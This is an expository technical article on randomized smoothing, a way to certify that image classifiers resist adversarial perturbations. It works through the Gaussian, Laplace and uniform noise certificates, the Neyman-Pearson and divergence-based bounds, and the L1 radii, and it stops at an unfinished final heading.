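# Randomized smoothing beyond Gaussian noise and the L2 norm: noise distributions for L1, L0, L-infinity, patch, geometric and Wasserstein attacks

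## Smoothed classifiers and the different ways to limit an attacker

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. An ordinary classifier, most often a neural network that labels images, votes on many randomly altered copies of the same image, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. That label's share of the votes determines how far an attacker can alter the image without changing the answer. The best-known version adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the copies and limits the attacker by the straight-line distance between the original image and the attacker's version. Other limits on the attacker, such as a cap on how many pixels may change, call for other kinds of noise.

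### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. For every network and image they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled it a gibbon.

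Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. A unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by a small amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, the sum increases by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with the number of inputs, and a typical image network has more than a hundred thousand.

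*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual formal definition, in which x' is an adversarial example for x if the distance d(x, x') is at most some ε and the classifier labels the two differently. The definition doesn't specify d, and the choice of d and ε determines the threat model, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make.

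Most early defences were heuristics, and stronger attacks defeated most of them (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A certificate is meant to end this cycle of defences and attacks by proving that the label stays the same for every change in the threat model. By 2019, exact methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists, had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Smoothing avoids this limit because it does not analyse the network's internals, but it is sound without being complete. If it issues a certificate, no harmful change exists in the threat model, and if it declines, one may or may not exist.

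### Voting over noisy copies

The method involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is the ordinary model. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is largest.

The noise comes from a smoothing distribution, which the designer chooses. The base classifier can be any function at all.

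An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits suggests why such a vote might help. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, added to pixels that range from 0 to 1, made the digits nearly unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, computed to fool a particular network, brought its accuracy to zero. Harmful changes are rare among all possible changes, so random noise seldom hits them.

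The guarantee comes from the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of the clean image and the attacked image. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier f returns the winning label A on a noisy copy of the clean image. An attacker who adds a change δ shifts the centre of the distribution. If δ is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new distributions nearly coincide. Since f receives only the noisy copy, it must return A nearly as often as before. This limits how far the attacker can lower A's probability, and the limit is the same for every possible f. If that probability stays above one half after the largest possible drop, the smoothed classifier still returns A.

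For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state the worst drop in one line. A set of images with probability p around x has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) around x + δ. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point; Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, its L2 size. Setting that bound equal to one half and solving for the length gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved:

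R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The smoothed classifier returns A for every change whose L2 size is below R, the certified radius at that input. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of size 0.3 can lower A's share from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst. At the same σ, a vote share of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and a share of 0.6 gives 0.13.

A slightly more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up. Implementations usually set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which makes the two formulas agree. Cohen and colleagues also showed, by a likelihood-ratio argument, that the radius is tight, meaning that for any longer change there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed label flips. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the base classifier or different noise.

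Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network and used the share classified as A to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A. With their settings, the chance of certifying a radius that did not hold was at most 0.1% per image.

That share must be calculated over all the copies, including discarded ones. Khilji and colleagues consider a system that discards nine noisy copies in ten, perhaps because the model has low confidence on them, and classifies nine tenths of the rest as A. A's true share is 0.09, so applying the formula to 0.9 instead can certify a radius within which the label changes. In their one-dimensional example with σ = 1, counting only the copies that were kept gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

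To compare whole classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy at a stated radius, which is the share of test inputs that are labelled correctly and certified at that radius or beyond. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best σ for each radius. Those figures are now out of date. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested a 2023 design that first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. With σ = 0.5, the design certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0.

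At radius 2.0, the same classifier certified no images. Sun and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image, and even a unanimous vote of that size proves only that p_A is above roughly 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 1.6 here. More noise raises the maximum certifiable radius but also destroys more of the image, so raising σ to 1.0 increased certified accuracy to 24.0% at radius 2.0 and reduced it to 47.8% at radius 0.5.

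The base classifier must therefore be good at recognising noisy images, which an ordinary network is not. Cohen and colleagues note that in high dimension noisy images and natural ones hardly overlap, so a network trained on clean photographs was not trained on anything like the copies it has to label. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base classifier is trained without noise. The classifier has to handle the noise from any smoothing distribution, so a distribution is only useful if it gives a large radius at a given vote share and leaves enough of the picture for a network to reach that share.

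The other common complaint is that certification takes too much computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from a budget of 2,000 model runs per image and replaces the certification step with a single run, but its guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over future inputs, at most 5% of which are approved even though the attacker has flipped the label. On ImageNet, at an L2 radius of 0.14, the single-run test approved 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%.

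### Measuring a change

An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, and δ is the list of differences between the attacked image and the clean one. Most papers measure δ in one of four ways. The table shows two examples. In the first, 25 values change by 0.1. In the second, every value of a 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values) changes by 1/255, a single step on the 8-bit scale.

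| Size | Definition | 0.1 in 25 values | 1/255 in all 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, ‖δ‖₀ | number of values that differ | 25 | 150,528 |
| L1, ‖δ‖₁ | sum of the absolute differences | 2.5 | 590 |
| L2, ‖δ‖₂ | square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| L-infinity, ‖δ‖∞ | largest single difference | 0.1 | 0.004 |

(L0 is not a norm in the strict sense, since doubling a change leaves its L0 size alone, but the name has stuck.)

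Each measure of perturbation size describes a different attacker. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a sticker in a self-driving car's field of view as an example of an L0 attack, because it changes a few values by any amount, and a shift in lighting as an example of a change measured by norms such as L-infinity. L2 lies between the two. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8.

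With k = ‖δ‖₀ for the number of changed values, these inequalities always hold:

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁
- ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞
- ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖₂

The first line becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the other two become equalities when all k values change by the same amount. In the 25-value example, √k is 5, which gives 0.5 = 5 × 0.1 and 2.5 = 5 × 0.5.

The inequalities convert any certificate into one for another norm, but usually with a large loss. If Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 radius R, it also certifies an L1 radius R, because every change with L1 size below R also has L2 size below R. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore give one Gaussian formula for both norms. However, most of the L2 ball consists of changes that an L1 attacker with the same limit cannot make, and the noise needed to cover them degrades the image. For example, an L1 attacker who spreads a total change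 of 1 evenly over a hundred values produces an L2 change of only 0.1.

An L2 certificate may give no protection against L0 attacks. One value can change by as much as 1, so changing k values can produce an L2 change of √k. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore does not cover even one changed value, and a radius of 2 covers three. An L-infinity attacker may change all d values, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d, which shrinks as images grow. Converting an L1 certificate to L2 also divides the radius by √d. On a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an L1 certificate of radius 4 protects against L2 changes of up to 0.07.

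The loss comes from the geometry of the two limits. The changes within an L2 limit form a ball, and those within an L-infinity limit form a cube. The largest cube inside a ball touches it only at the corners, which in d dimensions are √d times farther from the centre than the faces are. Cohen and colleagues proved that when only the vote shares are known, the region Gaussian smoothing protects is exactly the ball, so no better analysis of the same vote shares can enlarge the cube.

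Some attacks fit no norm well. A patch attack replaces one contiguous block of the image with anything the attacker chooses. Anderson and colleagues show a stickered stop sign that people still read easily but that networks have misread. Rotating an image by a few degrees leaves its content intact but changes almost every pixel value, often by a lot. A Wasserstein attack moves brightness between nearby pixels, and its size is the amount moved multiplied by the distance.

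### From differential privacy to a tight radius

Majority voting over noisy copies of an input began as a heuristic. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how Cao and Gong sampled points uniformly from a small cube around the test image and took a majority vote over the classifier's predictions, without proving any guarantee about the result.

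Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, using differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without exposing any individual record. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε (the general definition also allows a small additive slack). They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the classifier's scores are private with respect to changes of a given size, no such change can alter any label's average score by more than a factor of e^ε. The top label therefore cannot change if its average score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, or 2.72 times when ε = 0.5. Their system, PixelDP, added Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image or to a later layer of the network, and it was the first certified defence for a network of ImageNet size.

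Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) improved this loose bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They replaced the privacy inequality with Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and obtained a larger L2 radius for Gaussian noise and an L1 radius for Laplace noise. Cohen and colleagues then derived the tight L2 bound. For a vote share of 0.9 with the runner-up at 0.1, the formula of Li and colleagues gives a radius of about 1.03σ and the tight one gives 1.28σ. Cohen and colleagues also dropped the privacy vocabulary, named the method randomized smoothing, and guessed that other noise distributions would suit other threat models.

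Others followed up on this guess almost immediately. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier results by Teng and colleagues for L1, Zhang and colleagues for L-infinity, Levine and Feizi as well as Lee and colleagues for L0, and Levine and Feizi again for Wasserstein attacks. Each group had needed a new derivation for its noise, so Yang and colleagues set out to find a general theory. They also found that for Lp norms with p above 2, including L-infinity, the radius that can be certified from vote shares alone shrinks as the number of pixels grows, whatever the noise.

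## A general recipe for turning noise into a certificate

The same calculation determines whether a certificate exists for any noise and any threat model. Noisy copies of the clean input follow a distribution P, and noisy copies of the attacked input follow a distribution Q. The designer chose the noise and so knows both distributions, but knows only p_A about the base classifier. The calculation finds the lowest probability that the winning label A could have under Q, given p_A. As with Gaussian noise, this minimum must stay above one half for every attack in the threat model.

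The certificate depends on the base classifier only through the set of noisy copies that the classifier labels A. We know only that this set has probability p_A under P, so the certificate must hold even for the set with that probability under P and the lowest possible probability under Q.

### Filling the worst-case region

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 while designing statistical tests to distinguish two distributions with as few errors as possible. Their solution has four steps.

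1. For each noisy copy, divide its probability under Q by its probability under P. This is the likelihood ratio.
2. Sort the copies from the lowest ratio to the highest.
3. Add copies to the region in that order until their clean probabilities sum to p_A. If the last copy overshoots, add only a fraction of it.
4. Sum the attacked probabilities of the copies in the region.

Suppose the noise can produce only four different copies, already sorted in the table.

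| Copy | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Likelihood ratio | Clean total so far | Attacked total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A label with a clean probability of 0.7 can fall to 0.3, which happens if the base classifier returns it on exactly copies 1 and 2. A label with a clean probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.6, so it still wins the vote. At a clean probability of 0.83, the label can fall to exactly 0.5, which happens if the base classifier returns it on copies 1 and 2 and two thirds of copy 3.

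No other region with the same clean probability has a lower attacked probability. Let t be the likelihood ratio at which the filling stopped, and suppose we replace some copies in the filled region with outside copies of the same total clean probability m. The removed copies have ratios of at most t, so they account for at most t·m of attacked probability. The added copies have ratios of at least t, so they add at least t·m. The swap therefore cannot lower the attacked total.

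For Gaussian noise these steps lead to the formula of Cohen and colleagues. The likelihood ratio of a copy depends only on how far the copy lies along the direction of the attack δ, and it rises in that direction. Sorting by ratio therefore sweeps a flat boundary across the space in the direction of δ, and the worst region is everything behind that boundary. The region's clean probability reaches p_A when the boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) beyond the clean image. The attack moves the centre of the noise toward the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, which lowers the region's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). The radius is tight because a linear classifier with this boundary loses exactly that much probability.

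Yang and colleagues do the same calculation by bounding the total probability of the labels other than A. Their growth function G(p, v) is the largest probability that any region with clean probability p can have after the attack v. The certificate holds if G(1 − p_A, v) is below one half for every allowed v. In the example, the probability of the other labels can grow from 0.1 to at most 0.4, which leaves at least 0.6 for A.

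The recipe is hard to apply to other noise, partly because the sorted region may have a shape whose probability is very hard to compute in thousands of dimensions. The four steps also deal with only one attack, so certifying against a threat model, which contains infinitely many, requires finding the worst one. Symmetry often makes the worst attack easier to find. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for a family of noise that includes Laplace noise, the worst L1 attack of size r changes one value by r and leaves the rest alone. For one of their noise designs against L-infinity attacks, the worst attack changes every value by r in the same direction.

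### The overlap bound

A cruder recipe needs no likelihood ratios. Draw the noisy copy of the clean input and the noisy copy of the attacked input together, from the same random draw, and arrange the draw so that the two copies come out identical as often as possible. Let Δ be the largest probability, over all allowed attacks, that they differ. The base classifier must give identical copies the same label. It can return A on the clean copy and something else on the attacked one only when the copies differ, which gives

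Pr(A on the clean copy) − Pr(A on the attacked copy) ≤ Pr(the copies differ) ≤ Δ.

So A's probability cannot fall below p_A − Δ, and the certificate holds if p_A − Δ is above one half.

In the four-copy example, adding the smaller of the two probabilities in each row gives an overlap of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The best arrangement therefore makes the copies differ with probability 0.4, which is the total variation distance between the distributions. For a label with probability 0.7, the overlap bound is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is exact. For a label with probability 0.9, the bound is 0.5, which is not above one half, so it does not certify the label. The Neyman-Pearson argument gives 0.6 and does certify it.

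The overlap bound subtracts the same amount, Δ, from every vote share. The exact argument subtracts less as p_A approaches 1, because the copies still outside the region are the ones the attack makes much more likely. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the overlap bound gives an L2 radius of 0.52, while the exact radius is 0.64. At a share of 0.99, the overlap radius is 0.66 and the exact radius is 1.16. Even a unanimous vote can't raise the overlap radius above 0.67.

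For some noise the overlap bound is exact. If the noise is uniform over some region, a copy is possible either under both distributions, with a likelihood ratio of 1, or under only one of them. Yang and colleagues show that the growth function is then p plus the share of the shifted region that lies outside the original one, capped at 1. An ablation defence, which hides part of the image, works the same way. Suppose the base classifier receives only 5 randomly chosen pixels out of 100 and the attacker may change one pixel. If the same pixels are chosen for both images, the copies differ only when the changed pixel is among the five. This happens with probability 0.05, so Δ is 0.05 and any vote share above 0.55 is enough for a certificate.

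### Slicing the noise, or moving it by tiny steps

For additive noise whose density varies smoothly, the overlap bound is too loose, and the worst-case region is usually hard to measure. Yang and colleagues developed two methods to address this.

Their level set method computes the Neyman-Pearson answer exactly by slicing the noise along its contours, the surfaces of constant density. Every copy on the contour of height h around the clean input has clean density h. If the filling stopped at likelihood ratio t, A loses the copies on this contour whose attacked density is at least t·h, which are those inside the contour of height t·h around the attacked input. Each slice of the lost region is therefore the part of one contour that lies inside another, shifted one. If the contours are spheres, that part is a cap whose size depends only on the two radii and the distance between the centres. Adding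 up the slices gives the region's clean probability, and a similar sum gives its attacked probability.

The method builds a table over a grid of attack sizes r. For each r, a binary search finds the t at which the region's attacked probability is exactly one half, and the program records the region's clean probability. This is the highest total probability that labels other than A can have on clean copies if the certificate is to cover an attack of size r. To certify an image, the program estimates p_A as usual and looks up the largest r whose recorded probability is at least 1 − p_A. The table depends only on the noise, so building it doesn't require running the neural network.

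The method relies on symmetry. For any single attack direction it gives an upper limit on the true radius, so the result is a valid certificate only if that direction is the worst one. Yang and colleagues could calculate the slices efficiently only when the contours were spheres or cubes.

Their differential method covers more kinds of noise. Move the input toward the attacked image in a straight line and watch p, the total probability of the labels other than A. It starts at 1 − p_A, and the label is safe until it reaches one half. Let s(p) be the fastest rate at which any region of probability p can grow, per unit of attack size and over all attack directions. (Yang and colleagues write it Φ(p), which would clash with the normal CDF.) If the growth never exceeds s(p), the input must travel at least

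R = ∫ dp / s(p), from p = 1 − p_A to p = 1/2,

before the label can change. R is therefore a certified radius.

Finding s(p) again means filling a region greedily. If the noise density is proportional to exp(−ψ), a small shift of the input in direction u changes the log-likelihood ratio of each noisy copy in proportion to the slope of ψ along u. The fastest-growing region therefore takes the copies with the largest slopes first. A region's growth rate is linear in u, so only the corners of the threat model's unit ball need checking. For L1 attacks, the corners are changes to a single value, up or down. For L2 attacks and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, s(p) is the height of the bell curve at the point that cuts off a tail of probability p, and the integral equals Φ⁻¹(p_A), the radius Cohen and colleagues had already proved.

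Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with noise whose density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖∞/λ), so the density of a noisy copy depends only on its largest absolute noise value. An L1 attack could, for example, raise the first pixel value.

- The slope along this direction is 1/λ if the first noise value is the largest in absolute size and positive. By symmetry this happens with probability 1/(2d), where d is the number of values.
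- It is −1/λ if the first noise value is the largest and negative, also with probability 1/(2d).
- For all other copies it is zero.

A region with probability p of at least 1/(2d) can take in every copy with a positive slope and fill the rest with copies of slope zero. Making the region larger adds nothing to its growth, so s(p) is constant at 1/(2dλ), and the integral gives

R = 2dλ(p_A − 1/2).

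If p_A exceeds 1 − 1/(2d), the remainder is too small to hold all the steep copies, and the formula gains a logarithmic term that grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. For a 32 by 32 colour image, p_A must be above 0.9998 for this to happen, and the extra term adds almost nothing at the vote shares that 100,000 samples can establish. If λ is set so that each value has a standard deviation of 1, the L1 radius is 1.39 at a vote share of 0.9 and 1.70 at 0.99. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives a smaller radius at 0.9 (1.28) and a larger one at 0.99 (2.33).

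The differential method can give too small a radius, because it picks the worst region afresh at each step along the path and no single classifier need match all those regions. But the L1 radius is tight if every pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution with a log-concave density. Yang and colleagues prove that the radius is then the p_A-quantile of the noise on one value, and that a classifier that looks at a single value attains it. Their theorem covers Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise in one formula.

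They also compared the two methods on noise that decays exponentially with L2 distance. The differential method's radius was very slightly smaller in 2 and 4 dimensions and indistinguishable in 32 and 1,024. For images, then, the closed formula gives almost the same radius without the table.

### Summaries of the likelihood ratio

Other certificates use only a summary of how the likelihood ratio varies. They are often looser, but they can apply when the full set of ratios isn't available.

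Differential privacy keeps only the largest ratio in either direction, which is 4 in the four-copy example. The test of Lecuyer and colleagues divides the winner's probability by this ratio and multiplies the runner-up's by it. If the winner, A, has 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.1, these become 0.225 and 0.4, and the test fails. But the two changes can't happen together if there are only two labels. If the other label has at most 0.4 after the attack, A has at least 0.6, which is the exact answer.

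A similar loss appears with Laplace noise of scale λ, where an L1 attack of size r changes any ratio by a factor of at most e^(r/λ). At vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the test of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies attacks of size up to 1.10λ, while the tight radius is 1.61λ. Gaussian noise has no largest ratio, because the ratio keeps growing in the direction of the attack, so a privacy guarantee for it requires the small additive slack allowed by the general definition.

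The Rényi divergence, which Li and colleagues used, replaces the largest ratio with an average of the ratio raised to a power called the order, and is finite for Gaussian noise. *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) extended their work by studying how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee.

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) unifies these approaches. An f-divergence is the average of f(likelihood ratio) over clean copies, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different measures of how far apart two distributions are. For example, f(x) = x·log x gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the most familiar one.

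1. For the chosen f, find a number τ such that no allowed attack moves the distribution of noisy copies by a divergence of more than τ.
2. Among all possible label probabilities whose divergence from the clean ones is at most τ, find those in which the winner's lead over the runner-up is smallest. If the lead is still not negative, the certificate holds.

The second step is sound because labelling the copies cannot increase their divergence. Whatever the size of the image, this step involves only three numbers: the probabilities of the top class, the runner-up and all other classes combined. Several divergences can be used at once, each with its own τ, and the problem stays convex and easy to solve.

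For the four-copy example, the recipes give these lower limits on A's probability after the attack:

| Recipe | p_A = 0.7 | p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Overlap bound | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

At a share of 0.9, both divergences certify the label but the overlap bound doesn't. At 0.7, the overlap bound is exact and the divergences give weaker bounds. Neither kind of measure is always better, which is one reason to combine several.

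The KL and Rényi divergences can't reproduce the exact answer in general, but the full set of hockey-stick divergences can. A hockey-stick divergence adds up the amounts by which one distribution exceeds a fixed multiple of the other. Yang and colleagues note that using all of them isn't feasible in practice, and that Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise because they are harder to estimate for other kinds. Yang and colleagues also object that the method requires working out τ by hand for each pair of noise and threat model. For noise that decays exponentially in an Lp norm, the divergence method could handle attacks in the same norm but not in another. Yang and colleagues judged the resulting radii too loose outside the Gaussian case, citing their own better Laplace results. The models in that comparison were trained in the same way, but they were proposing a rival method.

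Divergences are most useful when the noisy copies can't be sorted by likelihood ratio. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, defend against an attacker who alters some of the training examples as well as the test image. Their smoothing draws a random subsample of the training set, adds noise to each example in it, and trains a model on the result. With n examples and k draws with replacement, the distribution is a mixture of n^k parts, and its likelihood ratios are too complicated to handle directly. But the clean and attacked mixtures consist of matching parts with equal weights, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between matching parts. A subsample with no altered examples contributes to that average only through the change to the test image. Each component of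 the defence gets its own bound, and simple rules combine the bounds. Rényi divergences are convenient here because they add up across independent noises.

*CRFL* (2021) applies the same optimization to federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. It adds noise to the model's parameters instead of to an image, and the certificate has a closed form for the KL divergence.

### Certification as an optimization problem

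Zhang and colleagues arrive at the exact answer by optimization. They look for the lowest attacked score among all functions with values between 0 and 1 whose clean score equals p_A. In place of the constraint they put a multiplier t, which they write λ. For any t ≥ 0, the probability of A after the attack is at least

t·p_A − (the sum over all copies of t·P − Q, counting only the positive terms).

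The formula holds because the attacked probability of A's region equals t·p_A minus the total of t·P − Q over the region, and that total is at most the sum of all the positive terms. With t = 1, this sum is the total variation distance, and the formula becomes the overlap bound. In the example with p_A = 0.9, t = 1 gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, while t = 2 gives 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, the exact answer. Any t between 1.5 and 4 also gives 0.6, since the filling stopped between a copy with a ratio of 1.5 and one with a ratio of 4.

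So the best multiplier is the likelihood ratio at which the filling stops. The overlap bound fixes the multiplier at 1, so it is loose when the best value is different. For each multiplier t, the sum in the formula is a hockey-stick divergence, and taking the best bound over all t recovers the Neyman-Pearson bound. In privacy terms, a single pair of privacy factor and slack gives one such bound, and the complete curve of pairs gives the exact one. Rose and Oprea credit Saxena and colleagues with connecting certification to these curves, known as privacy profiles, in 2026. The connection makes it practical to analyse training procedures built from many noisy steps.

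In practice, finding t requires a one-dimensional search. For noise with no closed formula, Zhang and colleagues estimate the sum by drawing noise samples and averaging the positive part of t minus the likelihood ratio. With 100,000 samples, the estimate is accurate to about 0.006·t at 99.9% confidence. This takes less compute than estimating p_A because the samples never go through the neural network. The calculation requires the density ratio at each sample and the worst attack in the threat model. The bound is valid for any t, and it is tight if the same attack is worst for every t, which Zhang and colleagues say holds in all the cases they study.

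### What the vote share leaves out

Every recipe so far is built for the worst base classifier with a given vote share, which a real network seldom is. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) compare the usual certificate with a perfect one, the lowest probability of A that any allowed attack produces for the network actually in use. They calculate the gap for uniform noise over a ball when the boundary between two labels is a cone. The sharper the cone, the larger the gap. In the extreme case, the other label's region shrinks to nothing, so the true probability of A is 1 under any attack, but the certificate guarantees only the fraction of the ball's volume that still overlaps its old position after the shift. In 3,072 dimensions, that fraction is about 0.6% for a shift of a tenth of the radius.

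Their theorem exaggerates the effect because it keeps the ball's radius fixed as the dimension grows, which shrinks the noise on each pixel value. If the noise per value stays constant, the gap in the extreme case settles at a fixed, nonzero size instead of growing toward 1, but the vote share still gives no way to detect it.

To check whether the problem arises in practice, Ettedgui and colleagues tested networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise on CIFAR-10 images. They measured the winning label's probability at the training noise level and again with slightly wider noise. If the usual certificate were exact at an image, that probability would have to fall as the noise widened. It rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificate is too pessimistic for those images, but the test doesn't measure by how much.

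The remedy is to measure the base classifier under several noise distributions but still vote under only one. Each extra measurement rules out some of the classifiers that the certificate would otherwise have to cover. A generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma by Chernoff and Scheffé handles all the constraints at once by comparing the voting noise's density with a weighted sum of the others. The extra noise plays no part in the vote, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. With enough noise distributions, the certificate comes arbitrarily close to the perfect one, but in the general proof of Ettedgui and colleagues the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. Dvijotham and colleagues had already tried using more information about the base classifier's outputs. Yang and colleagues report that this calculation was 100 times slower than one based on the vote share alone, and Ettedgui and colleagues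 describe the improvement in the certificates as slight.

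## Laplace and uniform noise against L1 attacks

An L1 bound limits the total change to the input, which an attacker can concentrate in one pixel value or spread over thousands. For Laplace and uniform noise, the two usual choices, the concentrated attack is the worst case, so the radii are simple enough to derive by hand.

### Laplace noise

Laplace noise adds an independent random amount z to each value, with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The density peaks sharply at zero and halves with every additional distance of about 0.69b from zero. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale b.

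Suppose an attacker changes value i by δ_i. If value i of a noisy copy is the clean value plus noise z_i, it is also the attacked value plus noise z_i − δ_i. This multiplies the copy's likelihood ratio by exp((|z_i| − |z_i − δ_i|)/b), which is at most exp(|δ_i|/b) because the two absolute values differ by at most |δ_i|. Multiplying the factors for all the values adds their exponents, so no copy has a ratio above e^(r/b), where r is the sum of the |δ_i|. Laplace noise suits the L1 norm because this sum is the L1 size of the attack.

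On clean copies, the labels other than A have a total probability of 1 − p_A. The attack can raise it to at most (1 − p_A)·e^(r/b), and A keeps the rest. A's share therefore stays above one half for every attack smaller than

R = −b · log(2(1 − p_A)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Teng and colleagues derived this radius in 2019. With b = 1 and p_A = 0.9, an attack of size 1 can raise the other labels from 0.1 to at most 0.27.

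The radius is tight, as shown by a base classifier that uses only one pixel value. It returns A unless the noise has pushed that value more than R above its clean level, which Laplace noise does with probability ½·e^(−R/b) = 1 − p_A. If the attacker raises the value by R, the classifier returns A on exactly half the noisy copies, and any larger increase flips the smoothed classifier's label. Zhang and colleagues derived the same radius through their optimization framework.

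The privacy test of Lecuyer and colleagues gives an older and smaller radius. With two labels, A passes the test if r is below

(b/2) · log(p_A / (1 − p_A)).

| Vote share p_A | Privacy radius | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20b | 0.22b |
| 0.9 | 1.10b | 1.61b |
| 0.99 | 2.30b | 3.91b |
| 0.999 | 3.45b | 6.21b |

The two radii nearly agree when the vote is close, and the tight one approaches twice the other as the vote nears unanimity. The privacy test overestimates how much of its vote A can lose. If the attacker raises one value by r, the likelihood ratio falls to its minimum, e^(−r/b), only on the half of copies where the noise on that value was zero or negative. A label with more than half the votes must also appear on other copies, so its vote share can't shrink by the full factor.

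### Uniform noise

Uniform noise adds to each value an amount drawn evenly from the interval between −λ and λ. The noisy copies fill a cube around the image with sides of length 2λ, and an attack shifts the cube. If no value moves by more than 2λ, the share of the cube that still overlaps its old position is the product, over all values, of

1 − |δ_i|/(2λ).

Multiplying out such a product never gives less than 1 minus the sum of the |δ_i|/(2λ), so the overlap is at least 1 − r/(2λ). The overlap bound Δ is therefore r/(2λ), and the certificate holds for every L1 attack smaller than

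R = 2λ(p_A − ½).

Yang and colleagues credit this formula to Lee and colleagues (2019). It is exact because the overlap bound is exact for uniform noise and, among changes of the same L1 size, changing a single value leaves the least overlap. With λ = 1, raising one value by 1 leaves half the cube overlapping, while raising ten values by 0.1 each leaves about 60%.

With uniform noise, each unit of L1 perturbation removes the same share of votes, 1/(2λ), regardless of the initial margin, so even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most λ. The Laplace radius grows without bound as p_A approaches 1.

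### The rule that covers both

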